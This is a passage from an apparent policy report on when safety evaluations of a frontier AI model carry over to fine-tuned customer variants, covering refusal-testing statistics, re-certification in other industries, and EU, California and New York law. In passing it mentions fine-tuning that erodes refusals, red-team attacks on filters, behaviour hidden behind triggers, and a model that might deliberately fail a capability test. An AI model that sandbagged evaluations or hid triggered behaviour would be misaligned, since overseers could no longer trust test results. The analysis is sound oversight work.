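The 5% figure alone is not very reassuring. Developers now spend so much on fine-tuning frontier models that 5% could cover a large customer project, whereas a hundred examples were enough to cause damage in the experiments on small models. Most of the protection therefore has to come from the proviso. It would clearly exclude a run meant to reduce refusals if refusals were the relevant behavior. The bank's run is harder to judge, because everyone involved would sincerely expect no change and could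 be wrong.

Anthropic (2025) applied an earlier set of conditions in a pilot risk report about Claude Opus 4 and found that the report also covered Opus 4.1, but not Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5. So the company does not treat a shared name or maker as enough to extend a report to another model. European rules have a comparable shortcut for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed.

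In the February report, Anthropic also commits to reconsidering its argument if a new model goes into a setting where sabotage is a clear risk and fewer than 25 technical staff can meaningfully see its behavior. Another trigger for reconsidering is credible evidence that a major government relies on an AI model enough for the model to heavily influence high-stakes decisions. Both conditions are sensible, but Anthropic cannot read the Pentagon's prompts, so it may not find out when either applies. Anthropic acknowledges that its limited view of government use also makes realistic testing harder, particularly for behavior that an adversary has hidden behind a trigger.

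### How many prompts a new test needs

Suppose the supplier gives the bank's variant 300 harmful prompts and it refuses them all. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent prompts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 1%, that chance is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The supplier can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%, but not that it is much lower. The upper limit is approximately 3/*n*, so reducing it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts without a failure.

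The limit applies only to prompts like those in the test. Ten rewordings of one request are not ten independent prompts, and an attacker will look for the kinds of request the testers left out.

Comparing two models takes more data. Suppose the parent model fails on 1% of harmful prompts and the variant on 2%. The supplier wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference, which statisticians call 80% power, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference. The usual approximation for the number of prompts per model is

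*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98) / (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 2,300.

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal-distribution values for the 5% false-alarm rate and the 80% power. With only 300 prompts per model, the test would detect the doubling less than one time in five.

A finding of "no significant difference" is not evidence that two models are equally safe. Suppose the parent fails on 3 of 300 prompts and the variant fails on 6. The difference is not statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval runs from the variant failing about 1 percentage point less often to about 3 points more often. A supplier could get a reassuring result by running a small test.

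Unlike a standard significance test, an equivalence test starts by assuming that the parent and variant differ by at least a set margin. The variant passes only if the data rule this out. The supplier and customer agree on the margin before testing, as the largest difference they would accept. To show equivalence at the 5% level, the 90% confidence interval for the difference must lie entirely within the margin on both sides. If the customer only cares whether the variant is less safe, a one-sided non-inferiority test is enough.

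Choosing the margin is a safety judgment that cannot be derived from statistics. Even a margin of one percentage point would allow the failure rate to almost double if the parent model fails 1% of the time. The table gives approximate requirements. The last two rows assume that the variant is really as safe as its parent and that the supplier wants an 80% chance of showing it.

| What the supplier wants to show | Harmful prompts per model |
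|---|---|
| The variant's failure rate is below 1%, with no failures seen | 300 |
| The variant's failure rate is below 0.1%, with no failures seen | 3,000 |
| A rise from 1% to 2%, if there is one | 2,300 |
| The variant is less than 1 point worse than a parent that fails 1% of the time | 1,200 |
| The variant is less than half a point worse than that parent | 4,900 |

Giving both models the same prompts can reduce these numbers, because some prompts are harder than others for any model.

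Testing many variants is also likely to produce false alarms. If a developer tests 20 variants that are all exactly as safe as their parents, each at the 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. This assumes the tests are independent; the chance is somewhat lower if the developer compares all 20 with a single run of one parent. Staff who regularly see false alarms may start to ignore alarms.

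One remedy is to test each variant at a stricter significance level of 0.25%, but detecting a rise from 1% to 2% would then take about 4,400 prompts per model. Another remedy, which needs fewer prompts, is to retest only the flagged variants with fresh prompts and act if they fail again. That reduces the chance of a false alarm among the 20 variants to about 5%, but a variant that has become less safe could also pass the retest.

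### Whether every variant needs a full retest

The strictest position is that safety results apply only to the exact set of weights that was tested. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) takes this position in its proposed template for a safety card, a document that would accompany a model and describe its origins, safety training and test results. The template states that the listed properties "apply only to this specific release and checkpoint" (a checkpoint is one saved set of weights). Anyone who fine-tunes or redistributes the model must update or replace the card with new evaluations.

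The safety documentation a variant inherits from its parent model may be missing or uninformative. Researchers examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main public repository for open-weight models. Nearly all had a model card, the standard descriptive document, but only 75.2% of the 500 had any safety-specific fields. Safety sections often contained general warnings without saying what anyone had tested. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) warns that a model that passed its evaluation can have derivatives that would have failed, and that nothing ensures anyone evaluates those derivatives before use.

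Fully retesting every variant would be impractical and partly redundant. Repeating Trajectory Labs' 74-hour attack on Fable 5.1 for 20 variants would take almost 1,500 hours, and much of that would repeat work on filters that had not changed. A bank's variant has the same pretraining as its parent, so adding mortgage procedures gives little reason to repeat a long study of pathogen knowledge.

Chae and colleagues discuss a version of this objection, that mandatory disclosure is costly and often fails to inform people. They reply that developers are more sophisticated readers than ordinary consumers, and that the template should not ask for too much. Their advice is also milder than the disclaimer. They recommend at least a spot check of key safety scenarios after any fine-tuning, and ask developers to mark which sections of the old card remain valid and which need re-evaluation. This implies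 that some results do carry over.

The strict position seems right about refusals and propensities but too strong for capability ceilings. The results that carry over best are often the expensive ones, because capability studies and expert attacks on filters need skilled people. A developer can run and grade 1,200 harmful prompts mostly by machine, so cost is a poor reason to skip the tests that a variant most needs. Cost is a stronger objection when a customer changes the filters, since the developer then has to pay for new expert attacks.

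Chae and colleagues designed the template for open-weight models and excluded closed models whose provider keeps full control over deployment. Claude Gov falls between the two. Its weights are not public, but Anthropic can neither monitor nor alter the model after delivery. A card like this would suit such a variant quite well, even if only the customer could read it.

### The bank and defense variants

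The bank's assistant runs on the developer's servers with the usual filters, while the ministry runs its own copy on a closed network.

| Kind of claim | What it needs to carry over | Bank variant | Defense variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability ceiling | A measurement free of refusals, and no relevant new skill, data or tools | Carries over for weapons; new tests needed for anything its banking tools make possible | Carries over for subjects far from the new training; new tests needed for weapons and other military subjects |
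| Refusals and propensities | Does not carry over without new tests | New tests needed, mainly for accidental damage | New tests needed, with different grading for requests that are now permitted |
| Filters and monitoring | The same filters and settings | Largely carries over; recheck any probe that reads activations | Does not carry over; new attacks needed on the adjusted filters and the ministry's monitoring |
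| Security of the weights | The same hosting and controls | Carries over | Does not carry over; evidence must come from the ministry's network |
| Process | The developer repeated the process | Only for the steps it repeated | Only for the steps it repeated |

The bank can learn most of what it needs to know about refusals from a non-inferiority test. Its supplier would give both models the same harmful prompts, using the bank's system prompt and document formats for the variant. The bank and supplier would agree beforehand on how much worse than the parent the variant could do and still pass.

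The ministry's developer cannot treat all refusals alike, because it wants the variant to answer some requests that the parent model refuses. Before anyone sees the results, it has to divide the prompts into requests that are now permitted and those still forbidden. A comparison with the parent makes sense only for the forbidden requests. The parent's refusal rate on the permitted ones is the problem the ministry asked the developer to fix, so the test has to measure whether the variant answers them and whether its answers are correct.

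## How do other safety-critical industries re-certify a modified product?

Makers of security products, medical devices and aircraft often want to sell a changed version of something an authority has already assessed. Repeating the whole assessment for every change would be wasteful, so each industry has rules on which evidence the maker can reuse. The fictional defense ministry's developer could use much of these industries' procedure, though it works poorly for changes to a model's weights.

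### Security products

The Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards and firewalls. A laboratory tests a product against a written list of security claims, and a national authority issues a certificate. *Assurance Continuity* (CCDB, 2021), from the board that develops the standard, explains what happens when a certified product changes.

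A minor change has little or no effect on assurance, so the existing certificate extends to the new version, usually based on the developer's own analysis and tests. A major change requires new work by independent evaluators and a new certificate. The developer proposes whether a change is minor or major, but the authority decides.

The developer makes its case in an impact analysis report, which identifies the certified version and the evidence behind it and describes every change. The developer checks the evidence item by item to find what each change affects, then updates it, repeating tests where necessary, and concludes whether the overall impact is minor or major. Even after a major change, evaluators can reuse their earlier analysis of the unchanged parts.

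The size of a change is a poor guide to its importance. CCDB warns that a change to a very small part of a product can have "far-reaching effects" on assurance, while a widespread change may have none. Changing the security requirements that a product claims to meet is major even if the product stays the same. Several minor changes can also add up to a major one, so IPA, the agency that runs Japan's scheme, tells developers who have extended a certificate several times to compare the product with both the first certified version and the latest one. IPA also says that extensions are not meant for new products derived from a certified one, and a customer-specific variant is arguably such a product.

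Extending a certificate provides no assurance against attacks discovered since the original evaluation. For that, the owner can request a re-assessment, in which the laboratory tests the unchanged product against current attack methods. If the product does worse than before and the owner keeps the report private, the certificate stops being valid. AI models need something similar, because people keep finding new ways around a model's refusals even when its weights have not changed.

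The current rules, published in Japanese as CCDB's *保証継続* (2024), have the same basic structure. They let developers extend a certificate to changed versions until it expires, whereas the 2021 rules generally allowed this for two years.

### Medical devices that use AI

In the United States, a significant change to a medical device ordinarily requires a new application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). This is awkward for devices that manufacturers expect to retrain regularly, so Congress allowed manufacturers to get future changes approved in advance. Under the U.S. Code's *Predetermined change control plans for devices*, a change consistent with an approved plan needs no supplemental application.

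According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), such a plan should describe the intended changes, the methods for making and testing them, and their likely impact. The FDA decides beforehand which changes are acceptable and what tests they must pass. The manufacturer then decides whether a change fits the plan and records its reasoning.

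At a webinar on the previous version of the guidance, FDA staff gave the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. Its plan allows retraining to make detection faster if sensitivity (the share of cancers it finds) and specificity (the share of healthy tissue it does not highlight) stay above set levels. After retraining, the system processes images 20% faster and its accuracy is statistically equivalent to the original's, so the manufacturer can release it without asking the FDA again. But if the manufacturer wants to use the system with a different dose of the imaging drug, it has to submit a new application, because that change is not in the plan and could significantly affect safety.

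Changes under a plan must also stay within the device's intended use. FDA staff recommended including a table that links each planned change to the methods for handling data, retraining, testing and updating. They also said manufacturers should compare each modified version with the unmodified device and consider the combined effect of all the changes.

The FDA has begun to consider products built on general-purpose models. In August 2026, it published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices approved, summarizes it in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). The FDA paper proposes testing the final product as configured for use, "and not the foundation model standing alone." After a change, the manufacturer could rerun the same benchmarks. The FDA also asked for advice on what should happen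 when a supplier changes the underlying model.

One proposal in the paper would suit AI variants well. A model's developer could give the FDA a confidential file on matters such as the model's training data and known failures, and device makers could refer to it in their own applications. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that submitting the file would not authorize the model for any medical use, and that each device maker would still have to show that its product is safe and effective. The FDA has not adopted any of this as policy.

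### Aircraft

An aircraft design needs a type certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A company that wants to make a major change to someone else's certified design, such as converting a passenger jet to carry freight, has to apply for a supplemental type certificate. Under FAA (2024) regulations, the holder of the original certificate can either apply for a supplemental certificate or amend the original.

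The FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013) explains that the applicant has to evaluate the change and its effect on the product, but doesn't have to certify the entire aircraft again. The FAA's rule requires no new proof for areas the change does not affect. For affected areas, the FAA decides whether the change is "significant." If it is, those areas generally have to meet the latest safety standards, while other changes may only have to meet older ones.

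The FAA considers earlier design changes when it judges whether a new one is significant, because small changes to approved aircraft had accumulated into large differences. A change is automatically significant if the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold. The FAA's *Changes requiring a new type certificate* (2000) requires the applicant to apply for a new type certificate if the change is so extensive that it calls for a "substantially complete investigation."

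### The Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. Boeing had certified the MAX by amending the certificate of the 737, which the FAA first approved in the 1960s. The MAX had larger engines in a different position, which altered its handling in some maneuvers. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. In both crashes, false readings from a single sensor made MCAS do this repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

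*The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, a 2020 report by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, found that Boeing employees worried in 2013 that presenting MCAS as a new function could mean more certification work and pilot training. They proposed describing it outside the company as an addition to an existing system called Speed Trim. Boeing later made MCAS much more powerful, and key FAA officials did not know about the change. The company also never classified MCAS as safety-critical, a classification that would have brought closer scrutiny.

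The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of American and foreign aviation authorities, reported in 2019 that the certification documents contained no evaluation of MCAS as a complete, integrated function. The panel recommended that regulators judge changes by their effect on the whole aircraft.

MCAS resembled Speed Trim in some ways, so the description was partly true. It was harmful because the maker wrote it, had a commercial reason to make the change sound small, and did not correct the FAA's understanding when the software changed. An AI developer could make the same mistake by calling a variant "lightly fine-tuned," which describes how much training it had but not how much its behavior changed.

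Reform has been slow. In July 2026, an FAA advisory committee, the Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee (2026), was still recommending new examples of how to classify design changes. These would replace the examples in the FAA's *Establishing the Certification Basis of Changed Aeronautical Products* (2016), which was published before both crashes.

### One argument for a family of products

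These re-certification systems mostly deal with one changed product at a time, but an AI developer may have twenty variants of the same parent model. Engineers call a family of similar products, such as engine controllers for several aircraft, a product line. Ibrahim Habli and Tim Kelly, safety researchers at the University of York, have proposed ways to write safety cases for product lines.

The developer writes a shared argument for everything the products have in common and a separate module for each point where they can differ. For each module, the developer lists the claims it supports and the assumptions it depends on about the other modules. When an engineer replaces a module, the rest of the argument still holds if the new module supports the same claims and its assumptions are true.

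For AI variants, the shared argument could cover pretraining, the limits of the parent model's capabilities, and the developer's security. Separate modules could cover a customer's filters, its hosting and its permitted uses. If someone later found a mistake in the shared argument, such as reliance on a capability test that the parent model had deliberately failed, the developer would know at once which customers to warn.

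### The defense variant, step by step

In security, medical device and aviation certification, the maker lists the changes, traces each one to the safety claims it affects, and collects new evidence for those claims. Someone other than the maker then confirms the list, although for medical devices the FDA does this in advance.

To identify the baseline, the ministry's developer records exactly which parent weights, standing instructions and filter settings it tested. It also has to split its published safety report into separate claims, each linked to its evidence.

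**The developer should list the changes and trace them.** It already knows about the changes it made to suit the ministry, but it could easily leave out practical changes that nobody regards as safety decisions. For example, its engineers might also have compressed the weights to fit the ministry's computers and connected the model to a search engine for classified documents.

| Change | Claims it affects | New evidence needed |
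|---|---|---|
| Amended rules | Which responses count as failures | Lists of permitted and forbidden requests, agreed before testing |
| Retrained weights | All claims about behavior, and capability in military subjects | Tests of refusals, honesty and acceptance of oversight, plus military capability tests |
| New instructions | All claims about behavior | The same behavioral tests with these instructions in place |
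| Adjusted filters | Resistance to misuse | New attacks by skilled testers |
| Ministry hosting and monitoring | Security of the weights, and detection of misuse | A security inspection, and a drill in which testers send harmful requests to see whether the ministry's staff notice |
| Compressed weights | All claims about behavior | Behavioral tests on the compressed copy, not the original |
| Classified document search | Limits on capability | Capability tests with the search engine connected |

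None of the three industries would treat this variant as a small change. Under the Common Criteria, it would need re-evaluation because the amended rules change the claims. In aviation, the change would be significant because the original assessment assumed that the developer would do the monitoring. A change control plan could not cover it because military work is a new intended use.

Testers can collect evidence for several rows of the table in one round of behavioral tests if they use the final configuration, with the compressed weights and the ministry's instructions. If the variant fails, they can test each change separately to find the cause.

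**Someone else should confirm the list.** The ministry could hire a laboratory whose staff have security clearances, or use government testers who did not commission the model. The reviewers need the training records and configuration files, because with only the developer's summary they would be in the position the FAA was in with MCAS. They should also test a few claims that the developer marked as unaffected. For example, if the developer expects no change in biology knowledge but the variant scores higher on it than its parent, the trace is wrong and the reviewers should look for other mistakes.

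Re-certification can work without full public disclosure. Under the Common Criteria, only the developer and the authority receive the full impact analysis. The public gets a shorter report on the changes and the evidence they affected, without proprietary technical details. A government could probably publish a similar report on a military variant, without the classified details.

The developer and ministry could agree on a change control plan for routine retraining, such as adding new equipment manuals, with tests that each update must pass. They should compare every update with the first approved variant. If they compared each update only with the previous version and allowed the failure rate to rise by up to one percentage point each time, five updates that each added 0.9 points would all pass but raise the rate by 4.5 points in total.

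### Changes that nobody can trace

The procedure works well for filters, hosting and contracts, but much less well for the weights. An aircraft engineer can show that new seat fabric does not affect the engines, because they are separate parts with known connections. A model's weights do not divide into a part for military questions and a part for fraud. The row for retrained weights therefore has to list every claim about behavior, so tracing saves the developer very little work. This caution seems justified, because reductions in refusals have spread beyond the intended subject in small models and, to some extent, in Claude Gov.

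Behavioral testing can sometimes replace the trace. The FDA already accepts this for retrained devices. Retraining the cancer detector changes its weights too, but the manufacturer doesn't have to explain what each weight does, because it can measure whether the device still finds cancers. However, the detector has one task, and doctors can establish the right answers. A general-purpose model can receive almost any request, and testers can try only a small share of the possibilities. They may also miss misbehavior that appears only when a prompt resembles the training data.

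Comparing the internals of the parent and the variant might help testers decide where to look, but nobody can yet use such a comparison to show that a behavior is unchanged.

Testing is a better substitute for the trace when a variant has a narrow job. The bank could block requests unrelated to banking, which would leave fewer kinds of behavior to test, although someone could still disguise a harmful request as a banking question. The ministry can't restrict requests as much because it wants a model that can answer many kinds of military questions. The model's developer has to test widely after every change to the weights and may still miss some unintended changes.

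## When does the law require a variant to be assessed or disclosed afresh?

The law seldom requires anyone to assess a variant from scratch. In the European Union, whether a variant must be assessed or disclosed afresh depends mostly on who changed the model and how much computing power they used. California and New York require a new public report on a "substantially modified" model, but let the developer decide what that means. A voluntary European code contains the rules that come closest to addressing whether a model's safeguards still work.

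### Who is responsible for a modified model in Europe

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, meaning the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act says pose "systemic risk", must also evaluate their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

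The Act does not specify when a modified model gets a new provider, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) address this. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, order a recall, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

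For the original developer, the guidelines treat everything after the start of the main pretraining run as part of one model's lifecycle, including work others do on the developer's behalf. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, notes that when the original provider fine-tunes a model for specialization, this therefore never creates a new model. The fictional developer trained both the bank's and the ministry's variants itself, so under this rule both are versions of the parent model.

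The developer must keep the model's documentation current and assess its systemic risks throughout the lifecycle, so its existing duties extend to the variants. They also apply to a model run on a closed network, because the Commission counts copying a model onto a customer's own infrastructure as one way of putting it on the market.

Another company that modifies the model becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats it as an indication of such a change if the modification used more than one-third of the computing power used to train the original. The new provider's documentation has to cover only the modification. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the new provider takes on the extra duties.

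### How far fine-tuning falls below the threshold

Suppose a parent model took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train. The threshold for a company that modifies it is one-third of that, or 10²⁵. A fine-tuning run of 10²² operations uses

10²² / (3 × 10²⁵) ≈ 0.0003,

or about 0.03% of the original computing power. It would have to be a thousand times larger to reach the threshold.

Even that run is large for a customer project. The Commission gives a standard approximation for the operations needed to train some large language models, which is six times the number of weights times the number of tokens. For a model with 100 billion weights, 10²² operations would cover about 17 billion tokens, or more than 100,000 books. The bank's product manuals would contain far less text.

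Much smaller runs have damaged safeguards, including the one on 100 harmless examples that ruined Llama-3.1-8B's refusals. On a generous estimate of 100,000 tokens processed, that run took about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations. If a company cannot find out or estimate how much computing power the original model took, the guidelines set the threshold for a model without systemic risk at one-third of 10²³ operations, about seven million times as much as the Llama run took.

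The European Commission set the threshold high on purpose. Its *General FAQ* says that most fine-tuning will not make a company a provider, and that this lets developers build on existing models "without excessive regulatory burden." The guidelines acknowledge that few modifications may currently meet the threshold and call it primarily forward-looking.

### Modifications below the threshold

If the bank had licensed a model and fine-tuned it on its own computers, it would almost certainly stay below the threshold. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that neither the Act nor the guidelines settle who would then have to keep the model's documentation accurate. The firm takes this to mean that the original provider remains responsible, unless the company that modified the model releases it under its own name.

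That duty would be hard to carry out, because the Act does not require the bank to tell the original provider what it changed. Orrick advises providers to solve this by contract, which can require customers to report modifications, allow audits, accept limits on the kinds of fine-tuning they do, and pay any fines their changes cause. This could work between a bank and its supplier, but it works less well for open-weight models, because extra license restrictions can make the provider lose its exemption from some of the Act's documentation rules.

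Orrick also notes that the guidelines do not specify whether several small modifications count together. The firm recommends that companies keep a running total in case they do.

Customers who fine-tune through the developer's own service are probably in a clearer position. The Commission says that control of the weights may be an important factor in deciding who modified a model, and gives fine-tuning through a programming interface as an example. If the developer keeps the weights, its lifecycle duties would then cover the fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning on the same data could therefore leave the original developer clearly responsible if it keeps the weights but create a gap if it does not, even if the two resulting models behave identically.

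### What the Code of Practice requires after a change

The guidelines identify the responsible company but contain little about how it should test a changed model. Those details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act and may receive more requests for information. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the code that applies to models with systemic risk.

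The chapter defines "model" broadly. One model can have many versions, including some "fine-tuned for different purposes" and some with different tools or safeguards. For risk assessment, the term covers all the versions that together make up the systemic risk. These include the most advanced versions, any copies of them with few or no safeguards, and versions in wide use.

The ministry's variant would clearly count if the Act applies to it, since it is an advanced model with fewer safeguards. A helpful-only model that never leaves the laboratory would too. The bank's assistant is less obvious because it has one customer and is supposed to have the same safeguards as its parent, so a developer could easily decide that it adds no risk.

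Signatories must send a report on each model to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these rules. The report must describe the versions on the market or in use and how their safeguards and risks differ. It must also set out the principles the model should follow, the topics on which it should refuse, and its system prompt. The code does not state whether each version needs its own specification, but a report that gave only the public rules would be hard to reconcile with the duty to describe how versions differ.

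A signatory must update the report if it has reason to believe that its argument for accepting the risk no longer holds. Examples include access to new tools and further post-training that materially changes what the model can do or tends to do. A signatory that makes such a change deliberately and plans to put the changed model on the market must first complete a full risk assessment. The code lets it reuse any parts of the earlier assessment that are still appropriate.

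This trigger suits variants much better than the one-third rule does, because it depends on a change in the model and has no minimum amount of training. It would require the developer to reassess the ministry's variant before delivery, again if the Act applies. It could miss the bank's variant, because the developer itself judges whether a change is material and nobody involved expects one that is.

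The code requires lighter tests at "trigger points" during a model's life. The developer chooses these points and has to justify the choice to the AI Office. A developer could make every customer's fine-tuning run a trigger point, and would then probably catch accidental damage to the bank's assistant.

### The shortcut for "similarly safe or safer" models

A developer can avoid part of this work by showing, separately for each systemic risk, that a model is about as safe as one it has already assessed. The code names four such risks that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

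The developer first needs a "safe reference model," normally one that has been through the full assessment with an acceptable result and whose report the AI Office has received. The developer must also know enough about that model, which the code assumes for a company's own models, and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable. A model on the market before the chapter's publication in 2025 can serve as the reference without a full assessment. Some early variants could therefore derive their status from a reference model that nobody had assessed under the code.

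The new model must then meet three conditions. The code treats each version as a separate model in these comparisons, so a developer can compare a variant with its own parent. The table applies the conditions to the two fictional variants. It does not yet consider whether the Act covers the ministry's variant.

| Condition | Bank variant | Defense variant |
|---|---|---|
| The developer foresees no materially different way for the risk to arise | Probably met | Probably not met for cyberattacks if the ministry plans offensive operations |
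| Scores on light benchmarks of general and risk-specific capability are no higher than the reference model's, apart from negligible or harmless increases | Probably met, since banking documents add little relevant ability | Uncertain, because military training could raise some scores |
| No known difference in capabilities, propensities or safeguards could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk | Met unless someone finds that refusals have weakened | Not met for weapons or cyberattacks, since the variant has weaker refusals and looser filters |

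The weak point is the word "known" in the third condition, because a developer that never tests the variant's refusals will know of no difference in them. The second condition requires benchmarks only of capability, and no condition specifically requires the developer to measure refusals, although they are among the results least likely to survive fine-tuning.

A strict regulator could close this gap without changing the code's text. The condition also fails if there are other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk has increased, and developers must leave a safety margin for uncertainty. Given several years of published experiments on fine-tuning, a regulator could argue that developers should expect some loss of refusals until a test shows otherwise. The code does not require this reading, so much depends on how closely the AI Office examines developers' justifications.

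A similarly safe model is exempt from testing by independent outside evaluators, and the developer does not have to give them access to it after release. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the developer can also skip the regular six-month update of its report. The code does not require a public summary of the report either. The developer still has to explain to the AI Office why the model qualifies.

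For the bank's variant, these exemptions seem reasonable as long as someone has tested its refusals. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

### The exclusion for defense

Much of this may not apply to the ministry. Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes AI systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes." The exclusion applies whether or not the system has been modified, and whether the user is an army or a private contractor. The same article leaves national security to the member states.

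The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. According to recital 24, the Act still covers a system that a company supplies for both military and civilian purposes. If a ministry lends its military system to the police for ordinary law enforcement, the Act covers that use, and the police must make sure the system complies.

The exclusion is harder to apply to a parent model with both civil and defense versions, because it refers to AI systems, while the duties above concern models. A system is roughly a model plus the software that makes it usable. On one reading, the Act covers the civil version but not the ministry's. On the other, the two versions are still one model under the Commission's lifecycle rule, so the developer has to consider the defense version when it assesses the model's risks.

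The first reading seems more likely to prevail, given how firmly the Act excludes national security. Under that reading, a developer could submit a complete and accurate report on its civil versions without mentioning that a version with fewer refusals exists. But the second reading makes some practical sense, because the harm would extend beyond the military if criminals stole the ministry's weights.

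On either reading, a provider that sells a copy to an army keeps all its duties for the general-access model. The question may not arise for an American product such as Claude Gov, because the Act's rules for models generally apply only to models that reach the EU market.

### Substantial modification in California and New York

In the United States, the rules that bear most directly on modified models are state laws in California (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) and New York (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended in 2026). The two laws treat modified models almost identically. New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Wiley.

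Both laws cover "frontier models," which took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. The parent model in the European example took 3 × 10²⁵, so it would count as a systemic-risk model in Europe but fall outside both state laws. The fictional developer would need a parent trained with more than about 3.3 times as many operations for the American rules to apply.

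A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model." Neither law defines "substantially modified." Instead, each large developer, meaning one with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a safety framework that explains how it decides whether a modification is substantial, so in effect it sets its own test for when a modified model requires a report.

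This arrangement is partly enforceable, because a large developer can be fined for breaking its own framework. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation in California, and in New York it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A developer whose framework counted any intended reduction in refusals as substantial would have to publish a report on the ministry's variant, but a framework that counted only large gains in capability would not require a report on either variant. The New York law makes a new state office responsible for implementing it and contains a section on rulemaking, so that office may be able to set a common standard.

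A version that only a government receives probably counts as "deployed." Both laws define deployment as letting an outside party use, change or copy a model, or build it into other software. The definition has no exception for government customers and does not require a public release. It excludes giving someone a model mainly to develop or evaluate it, so a trial version for a ministry's testers might not count until the ministry starts using it for real work.

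The required report is short. It gives the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and "generally applicable" restrictions on use, along with the developer's website and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card that contains this information meets the requirement.

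The list does not require a refusal rate or a comparison with the parent model. The assessments cover only catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes or cyberattacks by a poorly supervised model, or a model evading control. If the bank's assistant became more willing to help individual fraudsters, the developer would not normally have to report it.

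Both laws also forbid developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models. A developer might break the law by giving a customer the parent model's safety report as a description of the variant, knowing that its results no longer applied. Statements that are reasonable and made in good faith are exempt, which would probably protect a developer who sincerely believed that the results applied to the variant.

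### Exceptions for government work

Several provisions reduce what the public would learn about an American military variant. Both states exclude "lawful activity of the federal government" from the definition of catastrophic risk, so a developer does not have to assess the danger of a federal agency's lawful use of its model causing mass casualties. It would still have to consider what could happen if someone stole the model.

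Developers may also redact reports for reasons that include protecting national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as the reason for the redaction permits, and keep the unredacted text for five years. This suits a classified variant fairly well, because readers could at least learn that something was removed.

California's law has a broader exception, under which the law does not apply "to the extent that it strictly conflicts with" a contract between a developer and a federal government entity. If a contract forbade the developer to reveal that a variant existed, the developer could presumably leave out the report altogether. If the contract did not mention disclosure, there would be no conflict and the developer would still have to publish. The customer and the developer can therefore create the exception themselves by how they word a contract that the public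 may never see.

If the fictional ministry were British, neither the federal-contract exception nor the exclusion for lawful federal activity would cover its variant. The developer would have to rely on redaction, which is permitted to protect the national security of the United States but not of Britain. Redaction is also permitted to protect trade secrets and public safety, so the developer might still be able to withhold a good deal.

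The bank and the ministry have few duties of their own under these laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's guide, says companies that only use, host or build applications on other companies' models are not frontier developers in New York. The definition depends on how much computing power a company has used for training, so a bank that fine-tuned a model itself would not ordinarily count as a frontier developer either.

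Someone who knows about a failure may therefore have no duty to report it. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, counted from when it discovers the incident or has good reason to believe one has occurred. If the ministry runs its variant on a closed network, the developer may never learn of the incident.

### The unsettled federal position

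Congress could still replace these state laws. California's law already gives way where federal law overrides it. In June 2026, two House members, one from each party, released a draft that would block state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft in September went further and would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies, and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

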